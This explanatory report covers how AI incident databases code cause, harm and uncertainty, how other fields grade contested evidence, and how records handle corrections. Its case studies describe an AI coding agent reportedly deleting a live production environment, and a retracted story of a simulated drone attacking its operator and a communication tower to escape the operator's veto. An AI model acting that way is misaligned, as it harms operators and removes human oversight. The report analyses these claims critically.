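Researchers who count incidents by cause usually work from labels rather than the carefully worded descriptions. The labels come from a taxonomy, a set of categories with a codebook of rules for applying them. A coder, either a person or a language model, reads the reports attached to a record and fills in fields such as the type of harm. The count can reflect doubt only if one of those fields can record it.

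A coder may be unsure whether the system was AI or ordinary automation, what technical fault made it fail, whether anyone suffered harm, how severe the harm was, or whether anyone intended it. The four main schemes for AI incidents handle these doubts differently.

### What do the four schemes record?

The AI Harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) requires an entity that experienced harm or the risk of it, and a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*). The link works much like the AI Incident Database's but-for test. A user's mistake in operating the AI can still lead to AI harm, but Hoffmann and Frase exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. They exclude it because nothing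 the train's AI did can be linked to the crash.

Under the codebook in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, coders can answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether AI was involved and whether its behaviour led to the harm. "Maybe" is useful but vague, because a coder would have to choose it both when the reports contain too little information and when two detailed accounts contradict each other. The codebook mentions conflicting accounts only for discrimination, where coders should mark "unsure".

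The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers a system's goal, its method and the technical fault that made it fail. News reports seldom explain the fault, so Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, ask coders to infer it from expert knowledge and similar incidents. Coders mark each label "known" if it is almost certainly right or "potential" if it is probably right. They also attach the passages that support a label and can explain their reasoning.

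In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential". The doubt is mostly about how the systems worked and why they failed. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists only three potential goals, with one incident each, but it lists convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, as a known technology in 47 incidents and a potential one in 39.

A "potential" label partly reflects earlier labels. If the first coders blamed face-recognition failures on limited training data, later coders who look up similar incidents will see that label and may repeat it. The growing count would then look like new evidence. The scheme also has no label for a cause that is possible but unlikely, or for one that the company denies.

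The MIT taxonomy's field for the main cause of an incident has three options: "AI", "human" and "other", which includes ambiguous cases. A language model fills in the field from the reports. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the model chose "AI" for 699 incidents, "human" for 281 and "other" for only 8. The true cause was probably ambiguous in more than 1 per cent of incidents. The low figure more plausibly reflects the news stories, which usually present a main cause.

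Mylius explains that the MIT tool's confidence rating reflects whether the reports contained enough information. Each incident gets only one rating, so it can't show that the event is certain but its cause is not.

The OECD's common reporting framework is a form for submitting incidents rather than a scheme for coding old ones. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory criterion is how the AI system relates to the incident. Submitters can choose more than one option, and the options include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error".

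| | CSET | GMF | MIT | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Yes, no or maybe | Goal and technology, each known or potential | Assumed | Assumed, but asks how the system relates to the incident |
| Cause | Direct link to the technology: yes, no or maybe | Technical faults, each known or potential | AI, human or other | Six kinds of link, plus "other" |
| Harm | Tangible and intangible harm, assessed separately | Not recorded | 13 types | Seven types, plus "other" |
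| Severity | Numbers of deaths and injuries | Not recorded | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic | Five levels, from hazard to disaster |
| Intent | Whether the system was designed to do harm | Not recorded | Intentional, unintentional or other | Intentional misuse is one kind of link |
| Confidence | "Maybe", notes, and flags for estimated dates and figures | On every label | One rating per incident | No field |
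| Source type | No field | Supporting passages, but not their type | No field | Role of the person submitting |
| Dispute | Only for discrimination | No field | No field | No field |

None of the four taxonomies has a general field for recording a dispute. The OECD's question about the source covers the person who fills in the form, not the sources of a news report. Someone who submitted the Amazon outage after reading about it would describe their own connection to the event, and the newspaper's four unnamed sources would appear only if the submitter mentioned them elsewhere.

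Missing information can also be mistaken for a finding. If a submitter leaves the OECD's box for "incident linked to the AI model" unticked, the incident may have had no link to the model, or the submitter may not have known whether it did. On the severity scale in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so readers of a chart can't tell a small loss from an unreported one.

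### Which incidents are hard to classify?

Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AI Incident Database's collection of more than 750 incidents, along with the CSET and GMF taxonomies, and found four recurring problems:

- Some incidents have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, it is unclear when the faulty parts came into use or when the harm stopped. An editor could also count one scandal or thousands of wronged families.
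- The same system can fail many people in nearly the same way, as when a translation tool repeats a gender bias.
- Harm may be visible only across a whole society. YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result, but it is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed.
- Facts may be unavailable to outsiders or lost to everyone, for example because nobody kept the logs.

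For repeated failures, they suggest grouping near-identical cases as "variants" of one incident. They also see a role for specialised databases, such as one for political deepfakes. Where facts are missing, they recommend following GMF in labelling confidence and keeping the supporting text, so that later editors can upgrade or downgrade a label.

These are sensible remedies, but the study didn't test them. It selected incidents that strained the database's rules and grouped them by theme, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. People who created the two taxonomies also helped write the study, so their preference for confidence labels is not an independent endorsement.

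The paper is more persuasive when it describes the limits of CSET's own work. CSET's team revised its definitions and added questions, which reduced disagreement among coders but did not remove it. Hoffmann and Frase say coders disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an AI camera filming a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered distress.

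### Do coders agree with one another?

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of incidents and chance would produce 60 per cent, kappa is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5.

Several studies have compared how people classify incidents with how other people and language models classify them. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) identified the work tasks involved in incidents, while *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorted responses to incidents into 32 subcategories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tested whether incidents matched questions about injuries from autonomous vehicles and about chatbots. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative pilot,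 coders also assigned incidents to the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act.

| Task | Kappa between people | Kappa between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks in 100 incidents | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 with revised instructions |
| Responses to incidents | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Autonomous vehicle injuries | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot incidents | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| EU risk level, 10 incidents | 0.56 | Below zero for four of eight models, before revised instructions |

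The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because the researchers refined the instructions and tested them on the same 100 incidents. The studies also used different tasks and coders, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, people agreed much more on which work tasks an incident involved than on the severity of harm, for which the MIT pilot's kappa was only 0.31.

In three of the five rows, the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. This can happen without the model being more accurate. If two people each have unusual habits of judgement, a model that gives typical answers will be closer to both of them than they are to each other. A model may also give different answers to the same question. In the MIT pilot's repeated runs, the most consistent model repeated its classifications 94 per cent of the time on average, and the least consistent 69 per cent.

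Perfect agreement between coders can hide doubt. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents into types of failure and agreed on every one (kappa = 1), but the engineer had flagged four of the cases as ambiguous. Lawyers' filings with invented citations, for example, could belong under hallucination (the mechanism) or legal liability (the consequence). Both coders made the same choice, so a reader who saw only their labels wouldn't know the case was ambiguous. The engineer's separate confidence ratings recorded some of this doubt, with "medium" for three incidents and "high" for the rest.

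There is little evidence on how often labels are wrong. Mylius estimated from spot checks in 2025 that the MIT tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents. Some of the larger gaps arose because reports were sparse or inconsistent.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, also by Agarwal and Nene, questions three of six sample entries in the AIAAIC Repository. One concerns journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, and the other two concern the material that Adobe and OpenAI used to train models. The sample was tiny and contained only entries from 2024 marked "Global", so the result does not imply an error rate of 50 per cent across the repository. The two training cases may not be errors, because the paper used an OECD definition that did not name intellectual property, whereas the May 2024 version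 does.

Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits of the databases, which could produce an actual error rate. The schema they propose in their other paper adds fields for an incident's causes and severity, but none for confidence in either.

### How would a coder label the December outage?

The dispute over the Cost Explorer outage is mainly about whether to blame Kiro's decision to delete a live environment or the engineer's excessive permissions. The table classifies each side's account under the MIT and OECD schemes.

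| Field | If the newspaper's sources are right | If Amazon is right | Can a coder record both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT: entity | AI | Human | No, though "other" can mean ambiguous |
| MIT: risk domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Probably human-computer interaction, which includes unsafe use | No, the model must choose one |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Unintentional | No conflict |
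| OECD: link to the AI system | Direct cause or contributing factor, plus human error | Human error | Yes |
| OECD: maximum autonomy | High, with no person in the loop | Unclear, as Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked first | Only by writing in "other" |

Coders must choose between "AI failure" and "human error" in the MIT entity field, and their choice affects the risk domain. A different choice would move the outage to another part of a chart without any new evidence. CSET's scheme avoids this problem because coders judge only whether the technology's behaviour led to the harm. A coder who trusted the newspaper's sources could answer "yes" and still think the engineer was at fault. However, CSET never coded the outage because it discontinued the annotation work in June 2024.

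The OECD's form looks like the best fit, since a coder can tick both "contributing factor" and "human error". But two ticks would normally mean that both things helped to cause the outage. Amazon accepts the human error and denies that AI was the cause, which is a different situation. The coder can make this clear in the text box that accompanies the options:

Under "contributing factor", an entry could record that four unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and that Amazon denies AI was the cause. Under "human error", it could record Amazon's statement that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which nobody has publicly disputed.

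Readers of the entry will understand the dispute, but software that counts ticks will still treat the two causes as equally well established. To fix that, the form would need a separate field beside each option to record whether the parties agree. The MIT team has suggested scoring the relevance of every category instead of choosing one, but equal scores for AI and human causes would be just as ambiguous as two ticks.

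### What does it cost to record more doubt?

Each extra field gives coders another chance to disagree. Suppose two coders choose the same cause for 80 per cent of incidents, and in 75 per cent of those cases they also agree on whether it is "known" or "potential". They agree on the full label only 60 per cent of the time. A project that reports only the lower figure will look less reliable than one without a confidence field, even if its coders agree on causes just as often. None of these studies tested the same coders with and without a confidence field, so the size of this effect is unknown.

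Detailed taxonomies also have more fields that coders can't fill in. Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in the CSET taxonomy and 18 in GMF. CSET's codebook says coders will probably lack the information to describe a system's technical methods and instructs them to enter "unclear". Careful coding also takes time. CSET had two people code each incident independently before a peer review, and it covered nearly 300 incidents in two years. The MIT tracker's software has classified more than five times as many. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) accordingly asks for enough categories to be useful, but not so much detail that they become unwieldy.

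Lower agreement is a smaller problem than blanks, because a researcher can merge "known" and "potential" causes later and report agreement on the merged label. If the coder never recorded the difference, nobody can recover it. Coders could avoid many blanks by recording a dispute only where one exists. For the December outage, they would record one for the cause but not for the intent, which both sides treat as accidental.

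## How do other fields grade uncertain reports?

Intelligence officers, drug-safety specialists and people who count war casualties often have to file reports that may be wrong. Each group uses a written scale to grade how well the evidence supports a report, so readers can learn something about the evidence from the label alone. American air safety instead splits the work between two agencies. One investigates accidents before it names a cause, and the other collects unverified accounts of mistakes and hazards and never rules on them.

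### Rating the source and the claim separately

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and the NATO alliance still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a manual on intelligence procedures, gives the grades these meanings:

| Grade | Letter, for the source | Number, for the information |
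|---|---|---|
| A or 1 | Fully reliable | Fully credible |
| B or 2 | Usually reliable | Probably true |
| C or 3 | Fairly reliable | Possibly true |
| D or 4 | Not usually reliable | Doubtful |
| E or 5 | Unreliable | Improbable |
| F or 6 | Not enough known to judge | Not enough known to judge |

A report that is probably true and comes from a usually reliable source is therefore a B2. Officers must choose the letter and the number independently, since a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. NATO also wants them to consider what access the source had to the information. An engineer who read Kiro's logs had better access than a colleague who only heard about the deletion.

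The US Army manual *FM 2-22.3* (2006) bases a source's letter grade entirely on their previous reports. A first-time source must receive an F, however honest they seem, so an F does not mean the source is unreliable. The manual gives information a grade of 1 only if other independent sources have confirmed it. A newspaper that has rewritten another's article does not count as independent confirmation.

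AI incident records often merge these two judgements. The AI Incident Database's entry on the December outage uses "reportedly" for both an interruption that Amazon confirmed and a deletion that only unnamed people have described. If the entry had graded each claim with a letter and a number, readers could have seen the difference.

### Separating the event from its cause

When a patient becomes ill after taking a drug, there is usually no doubt about the illness, only about whether the drug caused it. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish drug-safety body, have a scale that covers only the question of cause. The table shortens the criteria in the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*.

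| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, stopping the drug had a plausible effect, and the event is a specific, recognised medical problem. If necessary, it also came back when the patient took the drug again. |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, another cause is unlikely, and stopping the drug had a reasonable effect. |
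| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping the drug may be missing. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible. |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining it. |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it. |

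Most cases are "possible" or "probable", so assessors usually start with one of these and move up or down until the criteria fit. The last two categories separate cases that still need evidence from those that will probably never have enough. The AI databases' labels rarely make this distinction, although it matters to anyone deciding whether to check a record again.

Each grade applies only to one patient's case. The centre typically needs more than one case report to identify a safety problem with a drug, and it judges groups of cases by a different set of tests, according to its *Clinical assessment* page. Similarly, proof that Kiro caused one outage would not establish that coding agents make outages more common.

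### Recording a dispute as a dispute

Airwars, a non-profit organisation, tracks civilian casualties, mainly from air and artillery strikes. Militaries often deny responsibility for these, and researchers can seldom visit the site. Under Airwars' *Methodology*, each record has a grade for the harm to civilians:

- **Confirmed:** a military or armed group has accepted responsibility for the harm.
- **Fair:** two or more credible sources reported the harm, and a military was probably or certainly active nearby.
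- **Weak:** the claim has a single source.
- **Contested:** there are competing claims about who was responsible or whether the harm occurred.
- **Discounted:** the dead were combatants, another party was probably responsible, or the event probably hurt no civilians.

Airwars grades the strike separately from the harm, as declared, likely, contested or a single-source claim. The two grades can differ within a record. In one October 2023 case in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive, bombing reportedly injured paramedics who were treating civilians. Airwars graded the harm as fair, but only one source explicitly said who carried out the strike.

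Because "contested" is its own category, researchers can find every disputed case or exclude them all from a count. To do the same with AI incidents, they would have to read the descriptions one by one.

However, Airwars' top grade is a poor model for AI databases. A strike with dozens of witnesses and clear video can't be graded "confirmed" if the military responsible says nothing. An AI database that copied this rule would let companies decide which of their failures received the highest grade.

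The definitions can also change from one conflict to another. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) explains that sources in Gaza rarely name Israeli forces because the bombardment is so intense that they take Israeli responsibility for granted. Airwars therefore grades an incident there as "fair" if at least one source names the party responsible. This adjustment is sensible, but it makes the share of "fair" incidents in Gaza harder to compare with the share in other wars.

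### Separating learning from blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, investigators gather facts, analyse them and then determine a probable cause, though these stages can overlap. Outside organisations supply technical experts for the fact-finding, but the NTSB (2024) stresses that it alone analyses the facts and determines the cause. Its five board members vote on the result. After the December outage, by contrast, Amazon collected the evidence, decided the cause and wrote the public statement.

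The NTSB can also leave a cause open. In one case an aircraft lost all engine power at low altitude and the pilot had to land on water. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a loss of power "for undetermined reasons", and added that the pilot's failure to extend the flaps had made the impact worse. The finding separates the unexplained engine failure from the human error that contributed to the injuries. The MIT taxonomy has only one field for the main cause of an AI incident, so it cannot record both.

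Under the federal regulation *49 C.F.R. § 831.4*, one purpose of a National Transportation Safety Board investigation is to recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. American law also bars people from using the board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier to discuss a mistake without deciding who should pay for it.

For less serious events, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which accepts confidential accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA says in its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify these reports. The system began in 1976, after the fatal crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident on a United Airlines flight that October had foreshadowed the crash, but United had shared the information only within the company.

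Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the sender to clarify a point. NASA then removes identifying details and destroys the original. By the end of 2023, it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

An alert goes to an organisation that can check the problem and fix it, so NASA can send one without first establishing who was right. In 2023 it sent one about ramp procedures at an airport. The airport reviewed the case, found that a ramp controller had given a flight crew the wrong instructions, and began working with its controllers to prevent a repeat.

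Aviation workers have a good reason to report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration will not fine them or suspend their certificates for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days and meet other conditions, including a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of these to the authorities with the sender's identity.

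These incentives also affect how many reports people submit. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the aviation safety reference work SKYbrary, advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports.

AI incident databases use the same record to share lessons and to identify the companies allegedly responsible. Engineers can learn about the risks of giving an agent excessive permissions from the entry on the December outage, but the entry also names Amazon Web Services as the alleged developer and deployer of a harmful system. Companies are more likely to dispute the lessons of an incident when the same record accuses them.

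### Three grades for the Kiro claim

The table applies the first three scales to the claim that Kiro caused the December outage. The grades are the author's own illustration, and no organisation that uses these scales has assessed the case.

| Scale | Grade | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiralty code | F3 | The four people have no public record as sources. Their account is reasonably logical and agrees with some of what Amazon says. | Logs showing that Kiro's deletion took the service down would raise the number to 1. Logs showing that an engineer typed the command would lower it to 5. |
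| WHO-UMC | Possible | The outage followed Kiro's changes, by the sources' account, but nobody has said publicly how Amazon restored the service. | "Probable" if undoing the deletion brought the service back and Amazon found no other fault. "Unlikely" if the service began to fail before Kiro acted. |
| Airwars | Contested | The newspaper's sources blame Kiro's decision, and Amazon blames its employee. | "Confirmed" if Amazon accepted that Kiro's decision was a cause. "Discounted" if the logs showed that Kiro had deleted nothing. |

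The number in the Admiralty grade depends on how much the claim includes. "Cost Explorer failed" would get a 1, because Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree. "Kiro chose to delete the environment" would get a 2, because it is unconfirmed but plausible and nothing Amazon has published directly contradicts it. The full causal claim would get a 3.

The letter depends on who counts as the source. A reader who rated the *Financial Times* instead of the four people might reasonably choose a B for its record, but that record doesn't prove that the four people saw the deletion. A database that used letters would have to show which source each letter rates.

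The drug scale is the most helpful for judging Amazon's defence. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug and the patient collapses. The nurse made the error, but a doctor would still say that the drug caused the collapse. Similarly, Amazon's point about the engineer's broad permissions may show who was at fault, but it isn't a rival explanation for what brought the service down. The grade stays at "possible" because evidence about the recovery is missing.

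Amazon could also give Kiro the same task many times in a copy of the environment. Doctors usually can't run the equivalent test because, as the Uppsala Monitoring Centre notes, giving a patient a suspect drug again is rarely ethical. If Kiro often deleted the copy, the sources' account would become more believable. A few runs without a deletion would prove little, since AI agents can act differently each time.

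The "contested" grade is accurate but doesn't show how strong either side's case is. Amazon could keep the claim at that grade indefinitely by refusing to concede. The F3 code has the opposite defect, since a reader who saw only that code wouldn't know that Amazon had replied.

### Do trained people agree on the grades?

The best figures here come from Samet's study of the Admiralty code, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), which tested 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course. When Samet asked them to turn the grades into probabilities, their answers ranged from 40 to 80 per cent for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true".

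The captains agreed much more on the order of the grades. Samet had them estimate the probability that a report was true for 25 combinations of letter and number, then compared the rankings that each pair of captains' estimates produced. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The captains mostly agreed that a B2 report was more likely to be true than a C3, but they disagreed about how much more likely.

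Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the letter and the number as independent, as the Army's rules required. The others expected reliable sources to have accurate information. This was reasonable, because a source's record is the best available guide to a report when nothing else is known about it. When the two grades conflicted, the captains gave more weight to the number. On average, they thought a confirmed report from an unreliable source had a 75 per cent chance of being true, but an improbable report from a completely reliable source had only a 38 per cent chance.

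Officers who assign the two grades don't treat them as independent either. In an Army field exercise that Samet describes, 87 per cent of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2, so the ratings could do little to separate strong reports from weak ones. In a follow-up study, officers' ratings of the information differed from their instructors' answers 49 per cent of the time, and a flow chart did not help.

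These studies are about 50 years old, and Samet's 37 captains judged invented cases, but the studies still give good reason to doubt that training alone would make editors consistent. For drug reactions, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre says that standard categories can reduce disagreement between assessors, but that no system has been shown to measure the likelihood of a causal link precisely and reliably.

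Samet suggested replacing the two grades with one probability. This would suit AI incidents poorly. Testing editors' estimates would require checking whether about 70 per cent of the records marked "70 per cent" turned out to be true, and too few contested incidents are ever resolved to do this. A single number would also hide the reason for the doubt. A claim might get 50 per cent because two detailed accounts conflict or because hardly anyone has said anything about it.

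### Could AI incident databases grade their evidence?

Some AI databases already publish uncertainty labels, such as the GMF taxonomy's "known" and "potential" causes and the MIT tracker's confidence ratings. But these labels apply to a coder's classification, so a record could have a high rating from MIT and still depend entirely on one unnamed person. Paeth and colleagues recommend wider use of GMF-style labels, but this would not show whether five reports came from five witnesses or from one newspaper article.

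CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* goes further and calls for a standard classification system and an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. If the agency could demand logs, it could settle a dispute like the one over Kiro. But a failed spending dashboard would probably not count as significant, so database editors would still have to describe the evidence for many smaller disputes.

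AI incident databases can grade reports even though they have no investigators, which is a good reason for their editors not to announce a probable cause. Airwars grades incidents from public sources, and drug-safety assessors often have little more than a case report. An editor who has read the articles about an AI incident can usually say whether they contain more than one original account, whether anyone claims direct knowledge and whether the company disputes the cause.

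If grading took ten minutes a record, the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 would have taken about 25 hours, which seems manageable. The OECD's monitor adds about 29 entries a day, so grading them would take an editor nearly five hours every day. The OECD might prefer to have software assign the grades, but people would need to check a sample, because its software has already described Kiro's permitted changes as "unauthorized".

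Another objection is that a grade looks more exact than it is. Samet's results support this, especially for words such as "possibly" that readers interpret differently. Editors could reduce the problem by describing the evidence instead of estimating whether the report is true. Two editors are more likely to agree on "one original report, unnamed sources, company disputes the cause" than on "probable". Researchers could still use such labels to count incidents with and without the weakly supported ones.

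Publishers may also worry about being sued. Airwars mostly grades the actions of governments, which generally cannot sue for libel in England or the United States, but AI databases mostly name companies, which can. Cautious wording gives limited protection, because English law generally treats a person who repeats an allegation as if they had made it.

The wording of the grade affects this risk. "Probably caused by AI" adds the database's own judgement to the allegation. A label such as "one source, denied by the company" adds much less, because the editor can show that it is accurate. It also shows readers the company's denial.

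## What happens to the record when a report is corrected or collapses?

An evidence grade can go out of date when the person who told a story withdraws it, or when someone reads the original document and finds that it never supported the headlines. By then the first version has usually spread to news sites, databases and people's memories, and a correction has to reach each separately.

### The drone that attacked its operator

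In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's online summary, which The War Zone quotes, described "one simulated test" in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. Its training had taught it to prefer destroying the missiles, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. Later in the story, which Tuquero (2023) recounts in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, the drone was trained not to kill the operator and then destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using.

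The society said in a notice added to its summary on 2 June that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it "to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. That denial is weak evidence by itself, since the Air Force might want to hide an embarrassing test. Hamilton's retraction matters more because he was the only known source for the claim. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) concluded that there was no evidence for the original story, though the British fact-checkers could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run.

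News sites handled the correction differently. PC Gamer rewrote its headline, though the page's web address still describes a drone "going rogue". Task & Purpose, a military news site, corrected its text but in April 2024 still had the headline *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. That headline is literally true, because an Air Force officer did say this, but anyone who reads only the headline will be misled. Pires's article on the technology site Tom's Hardware was still headlined *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* in August 2026, more than three years after the retraction, although a reader had pointed out in the comments that none of it happened.

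Web searches turn up no entry for the story in the AI Incident Database (AIID) or the AIAAIC Repository. Under the AIID's current guide, editors presume that thought experiments don't belong. They also normally exclude model errors confined to testing, so even Hamilton's first version, in which nobody was hurt, would have been excluded. A strict rule about harm can therefore keep out a false story before anyone learns it is false.

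### The drone in Libya

The second story is harder to correct because nobody has retracted it. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts published a 548-page report on the war in Libya. The panel wrote that, a year earlier, forces backing the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Rešlová's legal case study, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the passage. According to the panel, unmanned aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", among them the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the soldiers and their supply convoys. The panel grouped the Kargu-2 with loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

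The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. Its maker, STM, says it can be operated manually or find targets by itself using machine learning. Two months after the report came out, *New Scientist* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* drew attention to the passage, and many outlets then asked whether a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

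The panel had not established this. It wrote "or", so either a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remote-controlled aircraft could have carried out any given attack. The panel described how the drones were programmed, but did not say that one had ever picked a target on its own or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

Even The Verge's sceptical article, which explained most of these gaps, appears to contain an error. The Verge wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drone attacks, but in the panel's full paragraph those words appear to refer to Haftar's Pantsir missile systems.

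Zachary Kallenborn, the drone researcher who wrote the *Bulletin* article, had been cautious from the start, writing that it would be a historic first "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack". He later told a reporter that the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that an autonomous drone harmed someone, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021). Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, was more doubtful. He noted that the same battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles, making it hard to attribute casualties to one weapon.

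NPR's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) also included these doubts. But Connecticut Public (2021) republished the article at a web address that refers to a first battlefield killing, though the text says the attack "may or may not" have been one.

STM denied that its drones had attacked autonomously in Libya. Its chief executive said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack, according to The EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia. This describes how STM expects people to use the drone, but STM did not necessarily see how the forces in Libya used it. Witnesses couldn't settle the question either, because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control, as Kallenborn told The Verge. The drone's settings or logs might show which mode it was in, but nobody has published them.

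### How do the databases record Libya?

The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 121, under the English title "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". The title and description are more careful than many headlines, since neither mentions a death. However, "allegedly" qualifies the use of the drone, which Kallenborn considers clear, and not the word "autonomous", so a reader would not learn that experts disagree about whether the drone chose its own targets.

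The record also has a machine-generated label for the entity presented as the main cause. In December 2026, the Japanese version of the page, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 121*, listed this entity as "AI". That label makes sense if the drone selected its targets, but "human" would fit better if a soldier steered it. The page has no editor's note about the dispute and does not include STM's denial. The three attached reports are all news articles, although the guide ranks a public document such as the UN report first.

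A March 2026 copy of the page had a fourth report, which opened with the claim that the Kargu-2 "may have" hunted down soldiers. The report was gone by August. The page gives no reason, so a researcher who cited the report in March could not tell whether an editor had found a fault in it or removed it for an unrelated reason.

Web searches turn up no OECD record of the Libyan attack. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), whose entries are written by software, does have a general entry on what the drones can do, *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025). A later entry, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), calls the July 2026 killings at a Ukrainian petrol station "one of the first confirmed cases" of lethal force by AI without real-time human oversight. The claim may be right, but the OECD does not verify its entries,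 so the word "confirmed" adds little support.

### The Amazon record eight months later

The March 2026 outages at Amazon's online shop fall between these cases. Amazon admits that one incident involved an AI tool, so the story did not collapse. But Amazon denied important parts of the story on 11 March, the day after the *Financial Times* published it.

On 18 November the OECD's entry on the outages still lacked that denial and still attributed failures at both the shop and Amazon Web Services (AWS) to AI-generated code. The entry counts the event as an incident on the grounds that the outages were "directly linked" to AI systems, so the disputed claim also supports the classification.

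AIM's entry on the earlier Kiro outage does mention that Amazon blamed user error. Timing probably explains the difference. The newspaper's first article about Kiro already contained Amazon's defence, so the software could include it. In March, the detailed rebuttal came a day later. A company that answers before publication is therefore more likely to have its answer included in the summary than one that takes a day to check its logs, even though the later answer may be more reliable.

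Software would have struggled to detect the newspaper's changes, made without a visible correction notice, but a person could have updated the entry without much trouble. *Governing AI Agents*, an article from the Wharton School, describes the same outages and includes Amazon's reply. A fair revision of AIM's entry would say "AI-assisted changes", attribute that phrase to Amazon's leaked briefing note and add that Amazon denies AI-written code was involved. It would also leave AWS out of the March outages or mark its involvement as disputed.

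Web searches turn up no AI Incident Database record of the March outages, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

### What do the rules require?

The AI Incident Database has an explicit rule for cases where later reporting undermines a central claim. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop adding the case or revise the record to show the uncertainty. Their examples are a forged forensic report and a disputed finding that a video is a deepfake. Editors should not keep a confident claim about AI merely because an earlier source made it. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, the record "may need to be reclassified or removed from the incident collection".

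Editors should also correct errors openly and add a note if they change which events a record covers. Other notes about later developments are optional, even for a reversal. The description should change only if the new information affects the essential event, the harm or the AI's role.

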